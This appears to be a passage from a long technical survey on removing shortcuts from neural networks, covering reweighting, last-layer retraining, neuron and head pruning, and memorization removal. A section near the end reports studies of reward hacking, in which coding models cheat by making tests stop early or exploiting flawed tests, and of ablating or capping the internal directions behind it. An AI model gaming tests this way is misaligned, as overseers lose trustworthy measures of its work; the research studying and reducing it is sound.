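The task may have been too easy, because most of the shortcut was evidently in individual words such as "she" and "Mrs". *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, an Alignment Forum post online by March 2025, reran the Pythia experiment and divided the 55 deleted features into two sets. Ten came from the embedding, where a feature can depend only on the token itself. Deleting just those ten gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% on the worst group, almost as good as deleting all 55. Deleting only the other 45 gave 84% on profession and 58.5% on the worst group.

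The post then tried an approach without the autoencoders, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training an ordinary linear classifier on Pythia's first layer with the same biased labels. This reached 93.7% on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, slightly above SHIFT with retraining. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, it reached only 86.5% on profession. The deletions left first names in place, and later layers may more clearly represent the gender a name implies, though the post doesn't test this.

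SHIFT removed the shortcut, but an experimenter with the same knowledge could have removed it by editing the text. In principle, SHIFT's judge might notice a shortcut nobody suspected, whereas deleting words requires knowing which words to delete. The biography experiment didn't test this, because Marks and colleagues chose gender as the shortcut and knew what to look for.

A better test would use a shortcut that doesn't depend on particular words. The post suggests using SHIFT to make a reward model (a network that scores another model's answers during training) less favourable to flattery, and to distinguish a model that does what people want from one that does what looks good to them. It reported no known attempts to use SHIFT on such problems. The human judge would also have a much harder task. "Husband" is plainly irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse, but a feature that responds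 to polite, confident answers could serve either goal.

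## Reweighting and retraining instead of removal in the Waterbirds dataset

When Yin and colleagues applied SHIFT to Gemma-2-2B, retraining the linear classifier did more for accuracy than deleting the gender features. Other researchers delete nothing. They keep the whole network and change how much each training example counts, or how the last layer uses what the earlier layers compute. They usually test these methods on Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious feature. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list the number of images in each group:

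| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Most of the same papers also use CelebA, where the task is to classify hair colour and gender is the spurious feature. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

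Sagawa and colleagues trained ordinary networks until they classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%, so the networks had probably memorized many of those 56 images. On the CelebA dataset, worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

### Making the rare groups count for more

The simplest remedy is group-balanced sampling, which draws training examples equally from the four groups. Waterbirds on land then make up 25% of the draws instead of 1.2%, so each of the 56 images appears about 21 times as often.

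Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimization) instead minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\theta$ is the network's weights, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Suppose the four groups, in the order of the table, have losses of 0.1, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.1. A change to the weights would halve the 1.2 but raise the first loss to 0.2. Ordinary training would reject it, because the average loss over all the images would rise from 0.12 to 0.19. Group DRO would accept it, because the largest group loss would fall from 1.2 to 0.6.

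The algorithm gives each group a weight. Whenever it draws an example, it raises the weight of that example's group by an amount that depends on the loss, then rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1. It then updates the network in proportion to the group's weight.

Group DRO can fail when a network can memorize its training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group, leaving no high group loss to reduce. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training, until Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorization with much stronger weight decay. Worst-group accuracy then rose to 86.7% on CelebA, and from 76.9% to 84.6% on Waterbirds. With ordinary training, the same weight decay lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, because the networks could no longer memorize the exceptions and misclassifying them added little to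 the average loss.

After more tuning, group-balanced sampling reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, and Group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%. Both methods need a group label for every training image. *Just Train Twice* (JTT, 2021), which came close to contrastive weight pruning on CelebA, avoids this by using a first network's errors to find the rare examples. It still uses group labels on a smaller validation set to choose its settings.

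### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrain much less of the network. They used a ResNet-50, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers. Its last layer multiplies these by weights and adds them up to get the logits. In their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), the experimenter

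1. trains the whole network on the unbalanced data in the ordinary way,
2. discards the last layer and freezes everything else,
3. takes all the validation images in the smallest group and a random draw of the same size from each of the others,
4. fits a new last layer to these images, with a penalty on the absolute sizes of its weights (an L1 penalty), and
5. repeats steps 3 and 4 ten times and averages the ten sets of weights.

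Each draw contains 4 × 133 = 532 images for Waterbirds and 4 × 182 = 728 for CelebA. The draws come from validation sets of 1,199 and 19,867 images, and the ten together use more images than a single draw.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over repeated runs where Kirichenko and colleagues list them.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
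| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 ± 2.4 | 46.9 ± 2.8 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Ordinary training on a balanced subset | Training and validation | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 88.3 ± 1.1 |

DFR therefore matches Group DRO with far fewer group labels. The 0.6-point difference on CelebA is well within sampling error, since the test set has only 180 blond men and a score near 88% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. However, DFR lowers average accuracy on data with the training proportions, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. As with SHIFT, some of this loss is unavoidable.

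### Was only the last layer at fault?

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the network had already learned to recognize the birds but gave the background too much weight in its last layer. To test this, they showed a trained network the same birds on a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% reached by a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained on images where the background always matched the bird type scored 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the ordinary test images.

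They also found that the logit for a whole image was approximately the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. This is the easy case from the cow-on-sand example. Ablation would set the background's contribution to zero, while retraining the last layer can reduce it and increase the bird's.

Retraining more of the network didn't help. In that comparison on Waterbirds, retraining the last two layers gave 93.1%, the same as retraining only the last one. Retraining every layer from scratch on the balanced images gave 35.6%, because a few hundred images are far too few to learn the features, though they are enough to reweight features the network already has.

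Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that Group DRO's advantage also lies mostly in the last layer. On Waterbirds, Group DRO scored 90.6% and ordinary training scored 68.8%. When they gave each network a new last layer fitted to balanced data, the Group DRO network scored 90.0% and the ordinarily trained network scored 91.1%.

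Some later methods retrained the last layer on held-out data as unbalanced as the training set and still reported gains, suggesting that retraining might help by itself. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the balance of each set separately, with three seeds per setting. Retraining generally helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They got the same result on Waterbirds and CelebA with a Swin Transformer, a different type of image classifier. The earlier gains came from hidden forms of balancing. For example, automatic feature reweighting (AFR) multiplies each held-out example's weight by $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability the original network gave the right answer. With $\gamma = 4$, an example at 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one at 0.9, and the low-probability examples come disproportionately from the rare groups.

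### Where the bird features came from

The networks in these experiments had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues varied this pretraining, and the table gives worst-group accuracy after they retrained the last layer.

| Training before the last layer is retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the biased dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
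| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The biased dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, nearly all of the useful features came from ImageNet, and the biased training added only about 4 points. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether a network can learn the intended rule from data in which a shortcut also works. CelebA provides better evidence, because a network trained only on its biased photographs reached 85.0%.

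The choice of base model matters more than the choice of method. With ConvNext Large, a newer image classifier pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, Izmailov and colleagues reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA using ordinary training and a new last layer. The larger ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, and a ConvNext that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 94%. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of how well a method learns features.

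Fitting a new last layer can also create an ability the original network lacked, much as a mask search can. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images of a 0 or a 1, then fitted a new last layer for each of three tasks the networks had never been trained on. The retrained networks distinguished 7s from 9s with 92.5% accuracy, coats from dresses with 92.1% and cars from trucks with 61.4%. High accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the original network had learned the intended feature, unless it exceeds a baseline like this one. When networks were trained on these tasks with a digit as a shortcut, and the digit didn't match the correct label in 1% or 5% of the training images, their accuracy after retraining exceeded the baseline on all three tasks. When the digit always matched the label, accuracy clearly exceeded the baseline only for the 7s and 9s.

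### What the new last layer still uses

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated DFR with five seeds. Accuracy on images of waterbirds on land rose from 72.9% to 92.6%. In the retrained last layer, 65% of the input neurons had a weight of exactly zero, so retraining had also pruned the network.

The zeros don't identify the background neurons, though, because an L1 penalty drives many weights to zero whenever there are more features than examples. Here there were 2,048 features and 532 images per draw. The pruning also accounts for less than half of the gain. Without the L1 penalty, Kirichenko and colleagues still gained 13 of the 18 points on Waterbirds, reaching 87.7%, and 39 of the 41 points on CelebA, reaching 86.0%.

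Le and colleagues also experimented with photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches onto malignant images for the balanced data and the test.

| Lesion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
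| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy rose by 21 points on malignant lesions without a patch, the group they set out to improve. But it fell by 17 points on benign lesions without a patch, so the average of the two rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. On images without patches, the network had mostly become more likely to answer "malignant". It did much better on images with patches, though it may have partly learned to recognize the pasted patches.

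When Le and colleagues looked at what activated individual neurons, they found some that responded to the lesion, some that responded to the patch, and some that switched from the lesion to the patch when a patch was present. DFR kept some of the neurons that switched. A last layer can only give such a neuron more or less weight as a whole, and a mask over neurons has the same limitation. This evidence comes from a few example images, and Le and colleagues warn that their activation maps may be inaccurate.

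The Waterbirds network also still encodes the background. Izmailov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the background from the network's internal state, and the classifier was correct about 91% of the time even in the worst group. DFR changes only the last layer, so later retraining that layer on biased data could bring the shortcut back.

### Penalties that suppress the intended feature

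A penalty on large weights needs no group labels, but it doesn't directly distinguish the shortcut from the intended feature. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analyzed several penalties in a linear model. Suppose the intended feature and the shortcut are identical in training, and their weights must add up to 1. An L1 penalty is the same however the weight is divided between them, so the model may put all of it on the shortcut. An L2 penalty, the kind used in weight decay, is smallest when the weight is split evenly, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1², so the intended feature gets only half of the weight.

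Hong and colleagues also state that an L2 penalty never increases the shortcut's weight, but this is not true in general. Suppose the answer equals the intended feature exactly, both features have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. With enough data and no penalty, the model gives the intended feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut 0. Minimizing

$$\text{average squared error} + 0.1 \times \text{sum of squared weights}$$

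changes these to 0.725 and 0.225. The penalty has made the model start using a shortcut that it had ignored. This strengthens their broader conclusion that penalties can suppress the intended feature along with the shortcut, or instead of it. DFR can use an L1 penalty more safely because its balanced images break the link between background and bird.

### Removal and retraining on the same data

A few studies have tried removal or editing on Waterbirds. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) disrupts one weight near the end of a trained network. It reports a higher worst-group score than every method it compares on Waterbirds, including those that use group labels, but not on CelebA. Editing a single weight is probably enough only when the shortcut is as separable as the background is in Waterbirds. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of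 Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) edits a trained network using 10 cleaned images and also reports a large improvement. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) pruned neurons from a ResNet-50 but measured each group's accuracy on the training images, so its results concern memorization rather than performance on new birds.

*NeuronTune* (2025) combines the two approaches by zeroing the neurons it identifies as spurious while retraining the last layer. Its analysis of a simplified model shows that this leaves the weight on the spurious component unchanged, so any improvement in that model must come from a change in the weight on the intended component.

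On CelebA, group labels seem to matter more than the choice between pruning and retraining. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reran several last-layer methods. DFR, which uses group labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.5%, while AFR, which infers the rare examples from the network's errors, reached 80.7%. Contrastive weight pruning, which also infers the rare examples, had reached 79.3% in a separate experiment. Just Train Twice scored 4 points lower in that experiment than in Kirichenko and colleagues' table, so the 1.4-point difference between AFR and pruning is not meaningful. The 2026 paper also found that the held-out groups need not be exactly equal in size, which helps when examples of the rarest group are hard to obtain.

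Last-layer retraining takes much less computation than a mask search. It runs each image through the network once, saves the 2,048 numbers that reach the last layer and fits a linear classifier to them, while a mask search has to run the network again at every step. Kirichenko and colleagues could retrain the last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes on one graphics processor. Retraining also reduced the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across five separately trained networks from 2.4 points to 0.2 on Waterbirds. Fewer removal experiments have measured this variation between training runs. Bhaskar and colleagues, for example, ablated heads in only one fine-tuned BERT.

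High worst-group accuracy may still depend on what the groups contain. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and most existing methods became noticeably less accurate. In one test of such a shift, one method's score fell by about 34.7%, though it had scored slightly higher than the paper's own method on the original data.

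### Editing the input instead of the network

In October 2026, Matton and colleagues introduced a method that averages over edited versions of the input and leaves the model's weights and training unchanged. Another model produces these versions by rewriting the input once for each value of the shortcut, for example once with the person as a man and once as a woman.

Suppose 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of the paralegals are women. In Matton and colleagues' model, making the person a man adds $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ to the score for "attorney", and making the person a woman subtracts the same amount. If the rest of an attorney's biography adds 1, the male version gets an "attorney" probability of 98% and the female version 13%. Averaging them gives 55%, so the answer is right whichever gender the original biography mentioned, but less confident than the 73%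 that the rest of the biography would give alone.

They fine-tuned six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data like this and then reversed the link at test time. They measured how often a model scored a random example of one class above a random example of the other, where guessing gives 0.5. For attorneys and paralegals, equal-weight averaging raised this score from 0.378 to 0.945, the same as fine-tuning on balanced data. In a second task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. Averaging raised the score from 0.077 to 0.676, but balanced fine-tuning reached 0.791. The method needs no labelled examples, but the experimenter has to know the shortcut and be able to edit it without changing anything else. It also has to run the model several times for every input, while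 retraining is done only once.

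## Removing neurons, heads and memorized text from large language models

Bhaskar and colleagues ablated heads in a BERT with about 110 million parameters, and Ahuja and colleagues' grammar network had 18 million. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) tried to remove shortcuts from language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). They looked for neurons that make a model confident because of patterns that hold only in a particular dataset, such as a link between a keyword and an answer.

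### Pruning the neurons behind confident answers

Pruning usually removes the neurons that matter least. Ali and colleagues remove the ones that matter most, on the hypothesis that in some layers these neurons carry shortcuts. They score neuron $j$ by

$$\text{score}(j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} w_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M_q(\alpha w_j)}{\partial w_j}\, d\alpha,$$

where $w_j$ is the neuron's weight, $M_q$ is the model's highest logit on question $q$, and $N$ is the number of questions. The integral adds up the changes in the highest logit as the neuron's weight grows from zero to its full size. The score is therefore the average amount by which the highest logit would fall if someone switched off that neuron alone. Ali and colleagues estimate it from gradients, as SHIFT does for features, because Llama 3.1-8B has 458,752 of these neurons.

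The scoring needs about ten questions from the benchmark's training set but no labels, since it uses whichever answer the model ranks highest. Ali and colleagues then use labels for the same questions to choose which neurons to remove. They go through the layers one at a time, remove the top-scoring 5%, 10% and so on up to 40% of the layer's neurons, and keep the combination of layer and percentage that gives the highest accuracy on those questions.

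The table gives percent accuracy on each benchmark's test set before and after pruning.

| Test | Llama 3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) | 59.3 → 61.0 | 66.7 → 69.6 | 65.7 → 70.5 |
| Knowledge in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 63.5 → 66.8 | 60.7 → 62.7 | 70.2 → 74.6 |
| Positive or negative sentiment (SST2) | 88.9 → 92.1 | 88.0 → 92.4 | 87.6 → 90.4 |
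| Sentiment on a five-point scale (SST5) | 48.8 → 50.7 | 45.7 → 48.2 | 42.5 → 52.9 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 75.2 → 82.4 | 86.1 → 87.7 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| Cause and effect (Balanced COPA) | 88.8 → 95.2 | 93.2 → 95.4 | 96.8 → 97.4 |

All 18 scores rose, while removing random neurons changed no score by more than 0.05 points. The choice of examples made little difference. With five different random sets of ten questions, Llama's accuracy on BoolQ averaged 82.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points.

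This is good evidence that pruning can adapt a large model to a benchmark with very little data, but weak evidence that it removed shortcuts. The test questions came from the same benchmarks as the ten examples, and none of the tests isolates questions on which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. If Llama answers "no" too often on BoolQ, pruning that made it answer "yes" more often would raise its accuracy without improving its reading, much as ablating heads in Bhaskar and colleagues' GPT-2 shifted it from one answer to the other. Ali and colleagues tested each pruned model only on the benchmark they had pruned it for, so they would have missed any damage to its other abilities.

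Fine-tuning on many labeled examples works much better than pruning. On the older Llama 2-7B, pruning reached 63.8% on XNLI and 78.1% on BoolQ, while fine-tuning on the full training sets reached 90.1% and 88.8%. XNLI's training set has 393,000 examples, so this comparison doesn't show which method would work better with only ten.

### Cutting twelve connections in GPT-2

An early attempt to remove a behaviour from a language model cut connections between components instead of removing the components. In 2023, *Circuit Breaking* tried to stop GPT-2 Small from writing toxic text. The researchers described the model as 11,611 connections among its heads, its MLPs, its input and its output. They then searched for a few connections to cut, minimizing

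$$\text{loss on ordinary text} - 0.2 \times \text{loss on toxic text} + \lambda \times \text{connections cut}.$$

The toxic text came from posts on the forum 4chan. The search cut 12 connections with zero ablation, and 84 with mean ablation and a factor of 0.15 instead of 0.2. The table compares both with fine-tuning on the first two terms of the same formula. Toxicity is an automatic classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for the model's continuations of toxic prompts.

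| Model | Toxicity | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Cutting 12 connections raised perplexity on ordinary text by less than 2%, but it left most of the toxicity in place. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of it. However, when ordinary text followed something toxic, the fine-tuned model's perplexity was about 16 times the original model's, so it had partly lost the ability to respond sensibly to toxic input.

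The researchers consider a behaviour removed when the model becomes bad at predicting examples of it. By that definition, the ablations achieved almost nothing. The model wrote less toxic text, but its loss when predicting such text rose by only 0.07 in one case and fell in the other.

### Deleting heads to stop recitation

Language models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. Memorizing these passages, like memorizing labels in modular addition, does not give a model a rule it can apply to new inputs.

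In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed attention heads from three models. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly. To choose the heads, they gave each one a gate and searched for gates to close. The search penalized both open gates and any increase in loss on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used no memorized passages. As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results of five random selections.

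| | GPT-2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 729 of 1,200 | 396 of 1,024 | 374 of 1,024 |
| Passages recited by the original | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Passages recited after chosen heads removed | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| Passages recited after random heads removed | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |
| WikiText perplexity of the original | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
| WikiText perplexity after chosen heads removed | 9.16 | 7.32 | 6.73 |
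| WikiText perplexity after random heads removed | 146.82 | 18.30 | 17.20 |

In GPT-2-XL, random pruning stopped slightly more recitation than the search did, but it ruined the model's predictions. So the search mainly found heads that the model could do without on Wikipedia text. It didn't locate the memorized passages, and removing other heads, chosen with a different benchmark, also stopped most of the recitation.

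Recitation may be easy to disrupt because it requires a long run of correct tokens. If a model has a 93% chance of getting each token right, its chance of getting 32 in a row is $0.93^{32}$, or about 10%. So GPT-2-XL may still remember most of each passage even though it recited 91% fewer of them. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's measurements of the model's confidence also suggest this. On memorized passages, the gap between its two highest logits fell from 7.68 to 3.86, but that was still more than twice the gap of 1.76 on other text.

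It is also uncertain how much pruning harms the models' performance. The perplexity figures come from other parts of WikiText, and the improvement over the original model may mean that pruning specialized the model in Wikipedia articles. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro don't report how the models pruned for WikiText performed on anything else.

### Removing the directions that few passages use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited weights instead of removing heads, and tested a wider range of abilities afterward. Their method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a direction. A direction that stores one passage may have high curvature for that passage and almost none for the rest of the data, which makes its average curvature low. For example, a direction with a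 curvature of 100 on one passage in 10,000 and zero on the others averages 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 on half of all text and zero on the rest averages 0.5. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove memorized passages and keep the directions that many inputs use.

Merullo and colleagues write a layer's table of weights as a sum,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top,$$

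where each $v_j$ is a pattern in the layer's input, each $u_i$ is a pattern in its output, and $C_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between them. They estimate a term's average curvature as $\lambda_i \mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ measures how strongly the input pattern occurs in typical text and $\lambda_i$ how sensitive the loss is to the output pattern. They measured both on about 20 million tokens. Then, in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, they kept the terms with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the others to zero. The edit itself needs no examples of memorized text, although they used some to choose the layers.

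They compared this with BalancedSubnet, a mask over single weights that a search trains on examples of memorized passages.

| Edit | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Low-curvature terms removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The mask mostly suppressed passages like those it was trained on, while the curvature edit also worked on the quotations, which neither search had used. Both edits raised perplexity by at least 20%. A simpler edit, which drops the weakest components of the weight table without measuring curvature, did about as well in this model, with recitation rates of 3.0% and 17.5% and a perplexity of 22.49. In a 1-billion-parameter model, it left 39.6% of the quotations in place, compared with 27.7% for the curvature edit.

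The edited 7B model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source to read. It kept only 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66–74% on arithmetic. When asked to add up the sheep in three cities, it wrote the same reasoning as the original model, including "20 + 80 + 160", but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts fell most. Accuracy fell by 78% on naming companies' chief executives but hardly changed on naming countries' largest cities.

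Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may memorize sums, or may need rarely used but precise directions to calculate them. Their results can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, the edit removes parts of the model that few inputs use, including parts people may want to keep.

The same principle makes the method unpromising for removing shortcuts. A grass detector helps a network classify most photographs of cows, so the directions it uses should have high average curvature, and the edit would keep them.

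The clearest sign of a network switching to the intended rule came from an image classifier with 86 million parameters, which Merullo and colleagues trained with random labels on 10% of the images. Removing low-curvature terms reduced the share of these images given their random label from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised the share given their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, a little under half of the way to the 77.2% reached by a classifier trained without random labels.

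### Cheating on programming tasks

A model that writes code can earn a high score in training without solving the problem, for example by making the tests stop early. Researchers call this reward hacking. No published 2026 experiment seems to have reduced it by removing neurons, attention heads or a circuit, though AI companies' reports on their own models may describe such experiments. The closest experiments act on directions in a model's internal state.

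Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with three loopholes, and checked its solutions with a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward. By the end of training, it passed 86% of the flawed tests and 12% of the complete ones. The researchers then found directions for three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it, and working out how to exploit them. To find each direction $v$, they subtracted the model's average internal state when it showed little of the ability from its average when it showed a lot. They ablated a direction by replacing the internal state $h$ with

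$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the entire component of $h$ along $v$. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

Ablating all three directions lowered the cheating rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without the flawed tests fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. But ordinary failures also rose, so the model didn't simply replace its cheats with honest solutions, and Beigi and colleagues do not consider the ablation a clean fix. One likely difficulty is that solving a problem honestly also requires judging whether a solution is correct. As with BERT's word-matching heads, the unwanted and intended behaviours use some of the same mechanisms.

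Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, capped the strength of a direction instead of removing it. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and found the direction that separates its reasoning when it decides to cheat from its reasoning when it declines to. Capping the direction's strength at 2, for instance, reduces a strength of 5 to 2 and leaves a strength of 1 unchanged. Capping reduced cheating from 27% to 3% or less without significantly changing how many ordinary problems the model solved.

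Written instructions against cheating worked just as well, reducing it to 2%. Meek and colleagues expect instructions to become less reliable over long tasks. These results come from one model and mostly from one set of tasks. Constantly adding a direction that they had trained for the purpose worked best and eliminated cheating. The words closest to that direction made little sense as a list, so controlling the behaviour didn't require understanding the mechanism behind it.

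Removal can also target the reward model that scores a model's answers during training. *HARVE* (2026) uses pairs of good and cheating answers in which the reward model wrongly preferred the cheating one. From these pairs it finds directions associated with cheating, then subtracts them from the weights of the reward model's last layer. Across eight reward models, this gained 21.1 points, 13.7 more than the better of two fine-tuning methods. Removal did beat retraining here, but it still needed labelled examples of cheating.

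### Other components compensate, and training brings abilities back

A model can partly undo the effect of an ablation without further training, which researchers call self-repair. One cause is the backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. Another is that transformers rescale the contents of the shared channel before each component reads them. Suppose two heads add 3 and 1 in the shortcut's direction, and everything else in the channel adds up to 3 in a perpendicular direction. The total length is $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$, so after rescaling to a length of 1 the shortcut has a strength of 4/5, or 0.8. Removing the first head would reduce this to 1/5, or 0.2, if the scaling stayed the same. But the total length also falls, to $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.16$, so the strength is 1/3.16, or about 0.32. Rescaling alone has restored about a fifth of the loss.

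Self-repair is mainly a problem for methods that test one component at a time, because a component with a good backup looks unimportant. A search that tests a whole set of cuts together, as in *Circuit Breaking*, measures the effect that remains after any compensation. Compensation may also explain why weakening a component can do much less than removing it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studied heads that contribute to a model's compliance with harmful requests when prompts are deceptively worded. Scaling these heads' outputs had weak and inconsistent effects, but complete removal reduced harmful compliance and left harmless behaviour mostly unchanged.

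Large removals can leave too little of the model to compensate. After Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed 61% of GPT-2-XL's heads, the remaining heads spread their attention over many more tokens than before, but this didn't restore the recitation. The researchers suspect the attention spread because later layers were receiving altered inputs.

Further training can rebuild what an experimenter removed. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully erased the memorized passages, and, citing earlier research, they expect that more training would probably bring them back. Their tests suggest that much of the text was still in the model. The edited model reproduced an average of 6.6 tokens of a memorized passage before making a mistake, but 13.3 when they shifted the position of the prompt. In *Circuit Breaking*, the model could still predict toxic text almost as well as before, so further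 training would have had little to restore.

Suppressing a behaviour by retraining has the same weakness. When Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete tests, their model stopped cheating openly, but when asked directly, it could still work out how to exploit the flawed tests. It quickly started cheating again when they switched the reward back. Anyone who removes a shortcut should therefore expect it to return if later training rewards it, and should measure it again after any further training.

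### How well researchers can find circuits in the largest models

All of these methods act on large models without a full account of how the models work. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to produce such an account by breaking models down into understandable components and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that the team had shifted towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult to produce, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more practical. Anthropic uses tools that do this in its monitoring, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. The need for them is also growing, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

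Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise concludes that methods for explaining models have fallen behind the models' abilities, and that it is unclear whether current methods can handle the most serious failures.

Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that seemed to respond to unrelated things. One responded to both cats and cars, apparently because both contain a V shape. If this holds generally, experimenters could work with a model's own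 neurons without needing sparse autoencoders. Cammarata presents this view as a working hypothesis, and other researchers dispute it. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

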